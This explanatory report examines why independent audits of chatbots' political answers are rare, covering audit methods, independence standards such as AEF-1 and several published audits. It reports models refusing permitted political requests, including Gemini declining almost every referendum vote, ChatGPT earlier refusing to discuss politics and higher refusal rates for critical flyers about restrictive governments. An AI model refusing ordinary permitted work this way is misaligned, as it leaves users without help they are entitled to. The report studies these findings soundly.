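# Why independent audits of AI models on politically contested topics are rare

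## What it means to audit a chatbot's political answers

An algorithm audit tests a computer system from outside by sending it controlled inputs and analysing the outputs. With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the inputs are prompts and the outputs are answers, so the auditor needs neither the company's code nor its help. Political audits deal mostly with politically contested behaviour, meaning a model's outputs on matters where organised political camps disagree about what a good answer would be, such as whether a president has done a good job. Some auditors also test uncontested facts, such as the date of an election, where a wrong answer can also do political harm.

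An audit is independent if the auditors can choose the target, run the test, publish the result and repeat the test without the audited company's approval. Academics, journalists and civil society groups could all audit chatbots this way, but few do so regularly.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the audit method to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing. Studies of hiring follow the same logic. A researcher writes two equivalent résumés, puts the name Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, and randomly chooses which employer receives which. If Emily gets more replies, her qualifications cannot be the reason. The employers do not know about the experiment, and they waste some time on fictitious applicants.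 Scholars have accepted this because the test fails if its subjects know about it, and because the evidence is useful in court cases and policy debates.

Researchers later applied the method to software. Teaching slides from Penn HCI, a human-computer interaction group at the University of Pennsylvania, cite an early example from 2013, when Latanya Sweeney found that Google showed ads hinting at an arrest record 25% more often when a name sounded Black than when it sounded white. A year later, Sandvig and colleagues proposed the term "algorithm audit" and described several ways to do one.

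Sandvig and colleagues' opening example was SABRE, an airline reservation system owned by American Airlines that tended to list American's own flights first. US regulators responded in 1984 by requiring such systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for internet platforms. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed about what that part did. They thought researchers would learn more by feeding a system data and looking at what came out. The same reasoning applies even more to a language model, whose tendencies lie in billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

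Three of the paper's five designs carry over easily to chatbots. In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries to a platform and stores the replies. In a sock puppet audit, the script poses as a user, often through a false account. In a crowdsourced audit, real people put the questions, for pay or as volunteers. (The remaining designs are reading the code and surveying ordinary users about what they saw.)

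Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was, and no single landlord was important to the result. An audit of a platform's algorithm, by contrast, usually examines one named company, so Sandvig and colleagues expected such audits to meet "organized and powerful corporate opposition".

### The model and the product

A chatbot's answers are generated by a language model. The model's developer usually sells access to it through an API, an interface that lets software, such as an auditor's script, send it prompts. The deployed product is the chatbot or search feature the public uses, which adds hidden instructions, filters, memory and web search to the model.

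Any of these additions can alter a political answer. Hidden instructions, called the system prompt, may tell the model to avoid taking sides. A filter may stop a question before it reaches the model. Web search adds whatever is online that day, and memory may include the fact that the user votes Republican. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) sums up the difficulty by calling the systems dynamic (they change without notice), ephemeral (their answers often vanish when the user closes the page), embedded (other software surrounds them) and personalised (they adapt to the person asking). Algorithm auditors faced some of these problems before chatbots became common. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the method, already described the content that algorithms select as dynamic and ephemeral.

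NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours in September going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He reminded the chatbot that when he had raised politics before, it had told him only that it could not help. A response like this, in which a model declines all or part of a request, is called a refusal. This time ChatGPT offered to compare the candidates by criteria of his choosing. OpenAI may have changed the model or its instructions, Johnson may have worded his question differently, or his stored chat history may have affected the answer. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because nobody was asking ChatGPT the same question throughout that period.

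In their project AI Watchman, Metaxa and Engler ask models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week and record the answers. This is called longitudinal monitoring. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, they measured a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion that had gone by the following week. They do not claim to know the cause. An auditor who tested GPT-5 only in that week would have reported an unusually high refusal rate as the normal one.

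Results from the API may not hold for the product, or vice versa. An auditor using the API can fix the model version, leave out memory and send thousands of identical prompts, which makes it possible to compare models. This shows how the model tends to behave, but a voter using the company's app may see something else. Testing the app comes closer to the voter's experience, but the results are harder to reproduce and explain, since an odd answer could come from any of the product's layers.

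### One audit from start to finish

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) audits models through APIs and describes its method in enough detail to follow. The Board is a body of experts who rule on what Meta should allow on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, but the Board states that Meta had no role in the research. The study tested whether national laws against criticising rulers show up in the answers that models give to people in other countries. It covered ten large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

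The Board began by choosing ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws that penalise criticism of the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The report labels the first group restrictive and the second permissive.

The Board wrote seven prompt templates and filled in the blanks for each jurisdiction, so that only the target changed. Two templates asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether an authority had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The last two asked for a justification of violence against the authority and for a satirical poem depicting or endorsing such violence. Each template had four targets per jurisdiction: a named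 leader, an office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

In March 2026 the Board sent every prompt five times to every model, in English, from an internet address in Australia. It reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with the optional safety filters on both switched off. It gave every model the same short system prompt, an instruction to follow the user's instructions exactly. Seven templates, ten jurisdictions, four targets, ten models and five repetitions make 14,000 queries. Technical failures removed 476, leaving 13,524 responses.

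The Board then had to decide what counted as a refusal. It included obvious refusals such as "I cannot fulfill that request", but also flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral, and replies to yes-or-no questions that gave both sides equal space and no answer. Human experts labelled 1,090 responses, and the Board used those labels to build automatic classifiers for the rest. Pairs of reviewers then checked the classifiers by labelling a fresh sample of 390 responses without seeing the automatic verdicts. The classifiers matched the reviewers' final judgement 97% of the time.

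The refusal rates, over all ten models, were as follows.

| Type of request | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and poems | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material justifying or depicting violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the flyers and poems show a gap. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal for such material were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The estimate is based on only ten jurisdictions and its confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

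In one striking case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about President Xi Jinping, with the explanation that it could not make such material about any political leader, and then produced all five about President Trump. The Board warns against reading too much into such explanations, since a model's stated reason is not a reliable account of what caused its output. Comparing two leaders on one model also calls for caution because it rests on only five responses per leader, whereas the 14% and 34% figures each rest on nearly 2,000. Metaxa and Engler found in their preliminary work that a prompt needs fifteen to twenty-five repetitions for a reliable result.

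The Board says it does not know what caused the gap. The cause could be the training data, later adjustment of the models, deliberate restrictions or some mixture of these. Local law cannot be the whole explanation, because Taiwan has strong protections for speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The study did not test whether the user's language or location makes a difference, or try to reproduce what people see in an app or a browser. The models were tested with the filters off and an instruction to obey, so they may well have refused less than the products would, but the study cannot show whether they did. It also does not support general claims about later versions of the same models.

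The opinion questions were harder still to interpret. Models were more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one, and the Board coded such an answer as favourable to the government. But in 57% of those answers about restrictive governments, the accompanying reasoning mentioned risk, so a "no" could be a warning to a would-be protester rather than an endorsement of the regime.

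### Why people want such audits

Many people now use chatbots, and some ask them about politics. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily and that 13% use them to get news. Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults were using them in October for information about the midterm elections. Of that group, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That 40% amounts to about 3% of all adults, or some eight million people, though the figure comes from only 427 respondents.

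Other polls give higher numbers because they ask broader questions. In Verasight's April survey, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of US adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves a large minority who do at least sometimes, and 63% were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of 48 markets found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, noted that the same survey showed no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States.

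A chatbot's political answers can influence the people who read them. Metaxa and Engler cite a project that tested nineteen models on more than 700 political issues and found that answers dense with factual claims persuaded people most. Further training and prompting made the models more persuasive but less accurate. Even basic voter information can be unreliable. In a 2026 test reported by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time.

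Governments and companies have also made neutrality an official aim. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Metaxa and Engler call the order "misguided and harmful". Its supporters presumably want to know whether vendors comply, and its critics whether vendors are changing their models' answers to keep a customer. Both would need somebody to test the models. Among companies, OpenAI states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and Anthropic has published the automated test it uses to measure Claude's "political even-handedness". Without outside audits, the public must rely mainly on the companies' own accounts of how well they meet these aims.

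### What might deter auditors

Independent audits of chatbots' political answers may be rare for five main reasons. There is no agreed standard for a neutral answer, so the losing side can dispute any verdict of bias. Auditors may lack permission, because the terms of use that users agree to can restrict automated access and prohibit some kinds of testing. A company may retaliate by closing an auditor's account or suing, and a government may act against researchers whose findings it dislikes. Partisans may harass the people who publish. Finally, testing many models repeatedly costs money, which somebody has to provide every year.

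Fear of retaliation or harassment can deter audits even when neither occurs. This is a chilling effect, in which people abandon or soften lawful work for fear of punishment or attack. It is hard to measure because the missing studies leave no trace. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues identified most of the obstacles to audits. They discussed restrictive terms, hostile companies, the need for lasting funds and the lack of an "accounting standard" for algorithms, but not harassment.

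## What makes an audit independent, and how many qualify

In 2026 a newspaper, a public broadcaster and several universities published results from testing chatbots on politics. Whether independent audits are rare therefore depends on which tests count and how long the testers keep running them.

### The conditions of independence

An auditor can be independent in some ways but not others. If a company invites outsiders to test one model on topics it has picked, it limits what they can find, even if they publish freely. If the company sends the prompts and stores the answers, it could leave some answers out. An independent auditor must be able to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and repeat the test. It also needs money and access to the model from people who cannot withdraw them over an unwelcome result.

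A company's evaluation of its own chatbot does not meet these conditions, however carefully its staff do the work. Joint projects often meet some of them. For instance, the outside academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta helped set the questions, but Meta held the data.

Greater access can come with less freedom to publish. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers where redactions mattered. Someone with an ordinary API account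 sees far less of a company but can publish everything they find. Nearly all auditors of political answers work with this kind of access, and it limits them less than it would limit METR because they study what a chatbot tells the public.

Political audits also need to be independent of politicians. A party, campaign or government can choose the target, pay for the work or withhold the result, just as an AI company can. Work on independence in AI evaluation has focused mainly on independence from the companies.

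### The AEF-1 standard

The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, issued it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit, founded and chairs the Forum. METR and the research organisation RAND were among the other founding members. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

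AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the system, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The company under test must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any shares a competitor holds in the evaluator.

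The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for them to have no other significant business with the companies and to take no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks for funding that would continue even if the results were unflattering.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is not strict enough. The AEF-1 checklist question about employment covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, so somebody who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. In Bak-Coleman's example, METR's assessment of Anthropic, the entry for simultaneous employment was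 "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time.

He also notes that AEF-1 bars control by the company under test but does not expressly bar control by its rivals. This gap matters for political audits because some companies compete on politics. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, so a finding that ChatGPT leans left would help advertise Grok. If Grok's developer paid for the audit, readers would want to know, and many would discount the finding.

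In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traced the funding and careers of the Forum's members. He wrote that many of them belong to one network that grew on donations from the effective altruism movement, and that people move between that network and the AI companies. He establishes that these ties exist and that the checklist would miss some of them, but not that any evaluator changed a finding because of them, which would be very hard to show from outside.

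The checklist questions he quotes all concern AI companies. Someone auditing political answers would have to add a few, such as whether any staff work for a campaign and whether a donor also funds a party.

### Who controls the infrastructure

AEF-1 applies to an evaluator who already has access. Adan and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can get access on acceptable terms in the first place, and keep it. They call their framework PAAI, after its four headings of power, access, adequacy and independence.

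They distinguish two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. A joint exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes in 2025 shows the difference. Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and ran the principal tests, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running a model. Poverty can't fully explain this, because Canada, a wealthy country, has no documented model runs in any of the three joint exercises either.

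Adan and colleagues then examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. For the ten that ran evaluations, their scale of independence had four levels:

- none, where the evaluators had no documented control over targets, running or publication;
- minimal, where they contributed content but could not run or continue the evaluation;
- partial, where they controlled design and publication but depended on infrastructure that somebody could withdraw;
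- high, where they controlled design, running and publication and lacked only resources.

Adan and colleagues rated no project above partial independence if it designed its own evaluation but did not control the infrastructure used to run it. Masakhane, an African research community, received a partial rating for Uhura, a benchmark it designed and used on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It accessed the models through commercial APIs with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. Only two projects received a high rating. Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda was funded by a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti, a South African study of sentiment analysis, used its university's hardware and some cloud services.

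Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is weaker than it sounds. Their measure of independence includes the ability to run and repeat a test, so a team without infrastructure could hardly have scored high. They describe the result as a pattern documented in a small number of cases. None of the twelve projects audited answers to political questions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can close an auditor's account or retire a model, so an audit of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini cannot rate higher than partial on the scale, whoever carries it out. Models that developers release for download, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, are exceptions because an auditor can keep a copy and question it for years, and nobody can take it away. But the copy is not the product that voters use, so the auditor has more control but is testing something further from what the public sees.

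The rating probably understates how free such auditors are in practice. Anyone can open an account at the ordinary price, and a few hundred political questions look much like other traffic. If a company shuts out one auditor, another can send the same prompts, whereas no one can step in this way for an evaluator inside a company.

One of PAAI's coding rules fits political audits poorly. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as money under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot take it back during the funded period, but they treat a provider's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. The rule works for a single study, but an auditor who wants to question chatbots for ten years needs the donor to renew the grant several times, and a donor who disliked the last report can decline. All twelve projects relied on money or access with an end date.

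### What outsiders have tested

Several recent audits test which side a model takes. Schaul (2026) ran one for the Washington Post and reported it in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* He sent more than two dozen questions to six models through APIs and instructed them to answer each in no more than 30 words. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions, which covered subjects such as the death penalty and the electoral college. Schaul marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

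To check that the answers were stable, the Post asked each question five times. It sorted the repeats with a small open model from OpenAI, which agreed with the reporter's coding in 98% of cases, and the shares barely moved. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* (2026) gives the results by version:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
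| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya's 50% is surprising because the model comes from Gab, a right-wing social media site that advertises the model's conservative principles. The percentages are consistent with a thirty-question test, in which case each answer is worth about three percentage points. Claude and Grok would then differ by one answer, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini by twenty-two.

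The 30-word limit is the test's obvious weakness. Anthropic told the Post that the test did not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context. Thirty words are enough to mention two positions, as Gemini did in 93% of its answers, but the limit may still have made the other models look more one-sided than they would at full length. The Dartmouth and Stanford study had allowed longer answers.

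Researchers at CAISA, Denmark's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, used candidate tests, which are questionnaires published by Danish news media in which voters compare their opinions with those of candidates. In February and March 2026, the team put statements from the 2022 and 2026 tests to models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). All of the models came out at the centre or to the left of it.

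In another experiment, the team built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each should choose. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never recommended Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. This is more informative than a position on a left–right scale, because a model can be left of centre and still match voters to parties correctly. A model that never puts Venstre first will presumably give poor advice to voters whose opinions are close to a Venstre candidate's.

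Other auditors have tested the products themselves. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took fifteen false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread. For each, they wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

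In July 2026 NewsGuard entered all thirty questions by hand into six chatbots with web access and got 180 answers. NPR also collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of them display. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time.

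NPR and NewsGuard judged answers against fact-checks, so their verdicts are easier to defend than the Post's. For the same reason, most of their questions fall outside politically contested behaviour in the strict sense. For example, the question of who shelled a monastery has a correct answer, and the two main American parties do not disagree about it.

An audit by Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*, compared chatbots with search engines before the 2024 elections. The team built bots that clicked, scrolled and typed as a person would. The bots put neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for" to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and similar ones to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The bots ran from five European countries before the European Parliament election and from fifteen American counties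 before the presidential election. The team then counted which parties, politicians and issues came up and compared the counts with polls, earlier election results and media coverage.

In Europe, the search engines mentioned the far right more than any of these benchmarks would predict. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters than to Democratic ones; the share was 62% with the economy excluded. The chatbots were more balanced, although ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right in Europe more than any other group. The evidence on chatbots is much more limited, because the data-collection bots gathered about 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers, split between two chatbots and two elections.

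The largest of these audits also followed the 2024 campaign. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to twelve models almost every day from July to November. They collected 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*), equivalent to putting every question to every model about 110 times. That schedule is hardly practical without APIs.

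Cen and colleagues asked their questions repeatedly, so they could track changes in how the models described the candidates. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent". They associated Harris more with "charismatic" and "compassionate", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers do not claim that the change of candidate caused these shifts. They also found that answers changed, to varying degrees, when the user mentioned being a Democrat or being Hispanic. Most models declined to predict the winner outright, but their answers to questions in the style of an exit poll implied a forecast. The team has published the data, so others can study the 2024 models' behavior even after the companies retire them.

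### How the audits compare

In all five cases the auditors chose the questions, ran the test and published the result themselves. They differ more on the remaining points.

| Audit | Auditor | Money and access | Repeatable without approval? | Deployed product? | Repeated? | Company response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul | Newspaper | Has a content deal with OpenAI; used APIs | Yes, while the models are on sale; code is public | No | Five times per question, in one study | Google and OpenAI could not reproduce findings; Anthropic objected to the format |
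| NPR | Broadcaster and ratings company | Used public chatbots and search engines | Yes, by hand | Yes | One round; NewsGuard has run similar tests | Google updated some answers; Bing stopped showing summaries for failed queries |
| University of Copenhagen | Academics | National research centre; commercial and downloadable models | Yes, most securely for the downloadable models | Apparently not | One period | Not known |
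| Damião and colleagues | Academics | Bots on public services | Yes, unless a company blocks the bots | Yes | At two elections | Not known |
| Cen and colleagues | Academics | Probably APIs | Yes, while the models are on sale | Probably not | Almost daily for months | Not known |

The auditors could all start without a company's consent, but they could not have made a company keep a commercial model available. The audits would all rate as partial on the PAAI scale, except for the portion of the Danish study that used downloadable models.

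The companies' replies are hard to assess. Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers that Gemini had given the Post, and OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT. They may have tested a different version, used the app instead of the API or dropped the word limit. The models' answers also vary, so the companies may have got different ones by chance. The Post published its code, so outsiders can at least repeat its test.

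Bing no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft, so users who type them are now less likely to be misled. But the change doesn't protect users from the next false story, and an auditor who repeated the old questions would record an improvement that might not extend to new ones. To measure progress, auditors therefore have to keep some questions secret, even though publishing all of them would make their work easier to check.

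### Hard cases

An advocacy group with a declared side can meet every condition for independence from AI companies. For example, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded in 2021 by former officials of the first Trump administration, could test chatbots for bias against conservatives. It could choose the models, pay for the prompts and publish its findings, and no AI company could stop it, but it would have an obvious preference about the result. The same is true of a progressive group testing for bias against minorities.

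Excluding groups with a declared political side would be a mistake. Many people who audit a chatbot's politics have political opinions, and readers can allow for a declared side more easily than a hidden one. The main danger is that a group could select its evidence, either by asking only about the ten subjects on which it expects to be offended or by running the test several times and reporting the worst result. If it publishes every prompt and every answer, its opponents can see which subjects it left out and test those themselves. This reasoning doesn't extend to an audit that a party or a government orders and can suppress, because the public may see only the results that suited the sponsor.

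Funding from a company whose model is being tested raises a harder problem. Meta funds the Oversight Board, whose study included a Meta model. Meta cannot withdraw the money it has put in trust, but the arrangement does not require it to add more. Uhura's credits from OpenAI gave less protection because Adan and colleagues could not determine whether OpenAI would renew them.

The Washington Post's content partnership with OpenAI is a looser tie. If the partnership counts as significant business, the Post would fail the condition that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed for evaluators inside companies. The Post disclosed the deal in the article and reported that OpenAI's model was the most one-sided of the six. The deal evidently did not prevent an unflattering story, but we cannot tell from published stories whether such deals ever discourage an editor from commissioning one.

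The Post's test was independent because nobody at OpenAI approved it. But the reporter used the API to test the model that powers ChatGPT, while the headline was about ChatGPT itself. The results therefore compare models under identical instructions rather than show the answers voters see. NPR and NewsGuard tested the products, but could ask only thirty questions because someone had to type them.

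### What the count supports

One-off tests are common. Whatever deters auditors has not stopped universities and newsrooms from running a test and publishing it. Besides the five in the table, there are the Oversight Board's study and the test of candidate lists that CyberScoop reported. Stephanie Brandl, who led the Danish study, says colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have similar results. NPR mentions audits by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and a study in *Nature* which found that models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The Post borrowed its questions from a study in which 10,000 Americans judged the slant of models' answers.

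Sustained audits are much rarer. Cen and colleagues ran theirs for one campaign. Chara Podimata, a co-author, told Kulp that the method should become "a staple of every election". Damião and colleagues covered two elections in one year and published in 2026, when the version of ChatGPT they had studied was two years old and the Post was already testing GPT-5.5. NewsGuard has retested some chatbots, but on questions of fact, for which it writes fact-checks anyway. Of these projects, only AI Watchman, which Metaxa and Engler run, tests models on contested topics every week on a schedule that doesn't end with an election.

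No census of political audits of chatbots appears to exist. A 2025 study by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, cited by Adan and colleagues, maps who evaluates the social effects of AI, a much wider subject. A count of political audits would require a search in many languages and a fixed rule for what to include, and the total would depend heavily on that rule. In their work on African projects, Adan and colleagues began with more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 and kept twelve. They still call the result a mapping, not a census.

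The audits described here are a weaker basis than that, because they are the ones that attracted attention, mostly in English. Journalists are more likely to report that a chatbot is biased than that it is not, and some auditors never publish their tests. The true number of one-off tests is therefore certainly higher, perhaps many times higher. A long-running audit is harder to overlook, because it produces repeated publications and other researchers reuse its data. A few more long-running audits may exist in other languages or in the private files of consultancies and campaigns.

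## Why there is no agreed standard for a neutral answer

An auditor of a chatbot's answers on politically contested topics must first choose a standard for grading them, and people who disagree about the answers tend to disagree about the standard as well. Arithmetic tests already have an agreed standard. If a chatbot multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398, Democrats and Republicans will both mark it wrong, and two auditors who ask the same questions will count the same errors.

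When Anthropic released a political test in November 2025, it wrote that there was "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that political bias means a departure from neutrality, which has no clear definition either.

Some philosophers doubt that neutrality is possible, and *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) collects their reasons. These philosophers argue that a moderate view is itself a political position, that staying out of a dispute helps whichever side is already stronger, and that checking an answer for neutrality requires either predicting its effects or knowing the intent behind it. Fisher and colleagues still think that a model can be more or less neutral, and they describe eight ways to get closer,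 several of which conflict. A model that refuses every political question treats both sides alike but helps nobody. Presenting every reasonable view requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable.

### One question, four standards

*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes asking several models whether the United States should abolish the death penalty or retain it, then asking Americans to judge the replies. They rated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen as quite left-slanted, one from Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted. Instead of relying on public ratings, an auditor could apply any of four standards.

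The first standard is equal treatment of mirrored prompts. The auditor asks for one essay in favour of abolition and another in favour of retention, then compares them. The model passes if the essays are equally thorough or if it refuses to write either. But a model could write two excellent essays and still recommend abolition to anyone who asked the original question.

A standard of balance requires each answer to give both sides a fair hearing. An answer about the death penalty, for example, would set the risk of executing an innocent person against the claim that some murderers deserve to die. This standard can lead to false balance. Hall recalls that in February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, it replied that each individual should decide.

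An auditor could also require answers to match public opinion. If most Americans want to keep the death penalty, a neutral answer would lean towards keeping it. What counts as neutral would then depend on whether the auditor uses Texan, American or worldwide opinion, and it would change when the polls do.

The last standard is factual accuracy. The model's claims about deterrence, cost or wrongful convictions must match the evidence, even if the evidence mostly favours one side. This standard does not determine whether anyone deserves to be executed, and somebody has to decide which factual questions the evidence has settled.

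Four careful auditors could reach different results for the same model if each used a different standard. Suppose a model asked about the death penalty lists three arguments for each side, including the argument that executions deter murder, and recommends neither side. The answer passes a test of balance. It fails a test of accuracy if the research does not support deterrence, and it fails a test against public opinion if the public clearly prefers one policy. A mirrored-prompt test cannot score this answer because it compares two essays, one arguing for each side.

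Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, takes the accuracy standard furthest. Developers train models to be honest and harmless, and he argues that a model trained well on both must lean left. In his view, honesty means following the scientific consensus, which people on the far right reject more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He considers avoiding harm and unfairness mainly progressive priorities, whereas conservatives also value loyalty, authority and the sacred. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are undermining the training.

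His point about honesty applies only to questions that evidence can settle. A model can get every fact about the death penalty right and still have to weigh retribution against the risk of a wrongful execution. His point about harm effectively means that developers have chosen one set of values over another, which is close to what their conservative critics allege.

### Questionnaires and votes

The simplest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, asks whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and places them on an economic axis and a social one. Models usually land in the left-libertarian quadrant. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) confirmed a left lean with their own measure, but found that the test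 exaggerates it for some models and that rewording the prompt changes the score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise concludes that taking the test once gives an unreliable estimate, partly because only 18 questions determine the economic score.

Questionnaires also cover politics in the abstract, and models may answer differently when given a real proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland. He gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections, then told nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 past referendums based on the official summaries. Gemini refused almost every time, which left eight models to compare. On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. On the referendums, most of them agreed most with centre and centre-right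 parties. Part of the change may come from the format, since the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two.

Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate. A left–right score would hide this. Barmettler also compared the models' votes with the actual results, the simplest version of the public-opinion standard. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome 97.9% of the time and Grok 60.4%. However, the public votes took place between 2021 and 2026, so some models had probably seen many of the results in training.

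### Asking the public to judge

The political scientists Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer used public opinion differently, asking people whether an answer seemed slanted, regardless of whether they agreed with it. Respondents saw answers from two unnamed models side by side. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 such judgements, covering 24 models and 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that respondents saw a left lean in nearly every model on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, although in a later run in summer 2025, respondents rated Grok furthest left.

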